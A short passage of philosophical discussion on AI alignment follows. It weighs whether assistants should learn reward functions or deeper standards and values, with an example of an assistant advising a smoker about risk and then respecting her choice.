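One reply is that a good assistant has to know what the person it is helping wants, so it still needs to predict preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function is appropriate for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other, such as choosing a route. A second reply is that people disagree about standards as well as preferences. Negotiators would need to know what the people affected care about, and they might still fail to agree. These replies show that a machine needs to learn people's preferences, but not that it should always act on them.

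De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help a woman smoke if she values smoking only because she falsely believes that it is almost harmless. A good assistant would probably tell her about the risk and then respect her decision. It can do that only if its model of her values shows that her wish to smoke depends on the false belief, and a single number for how much she values smoking doesn't show that.
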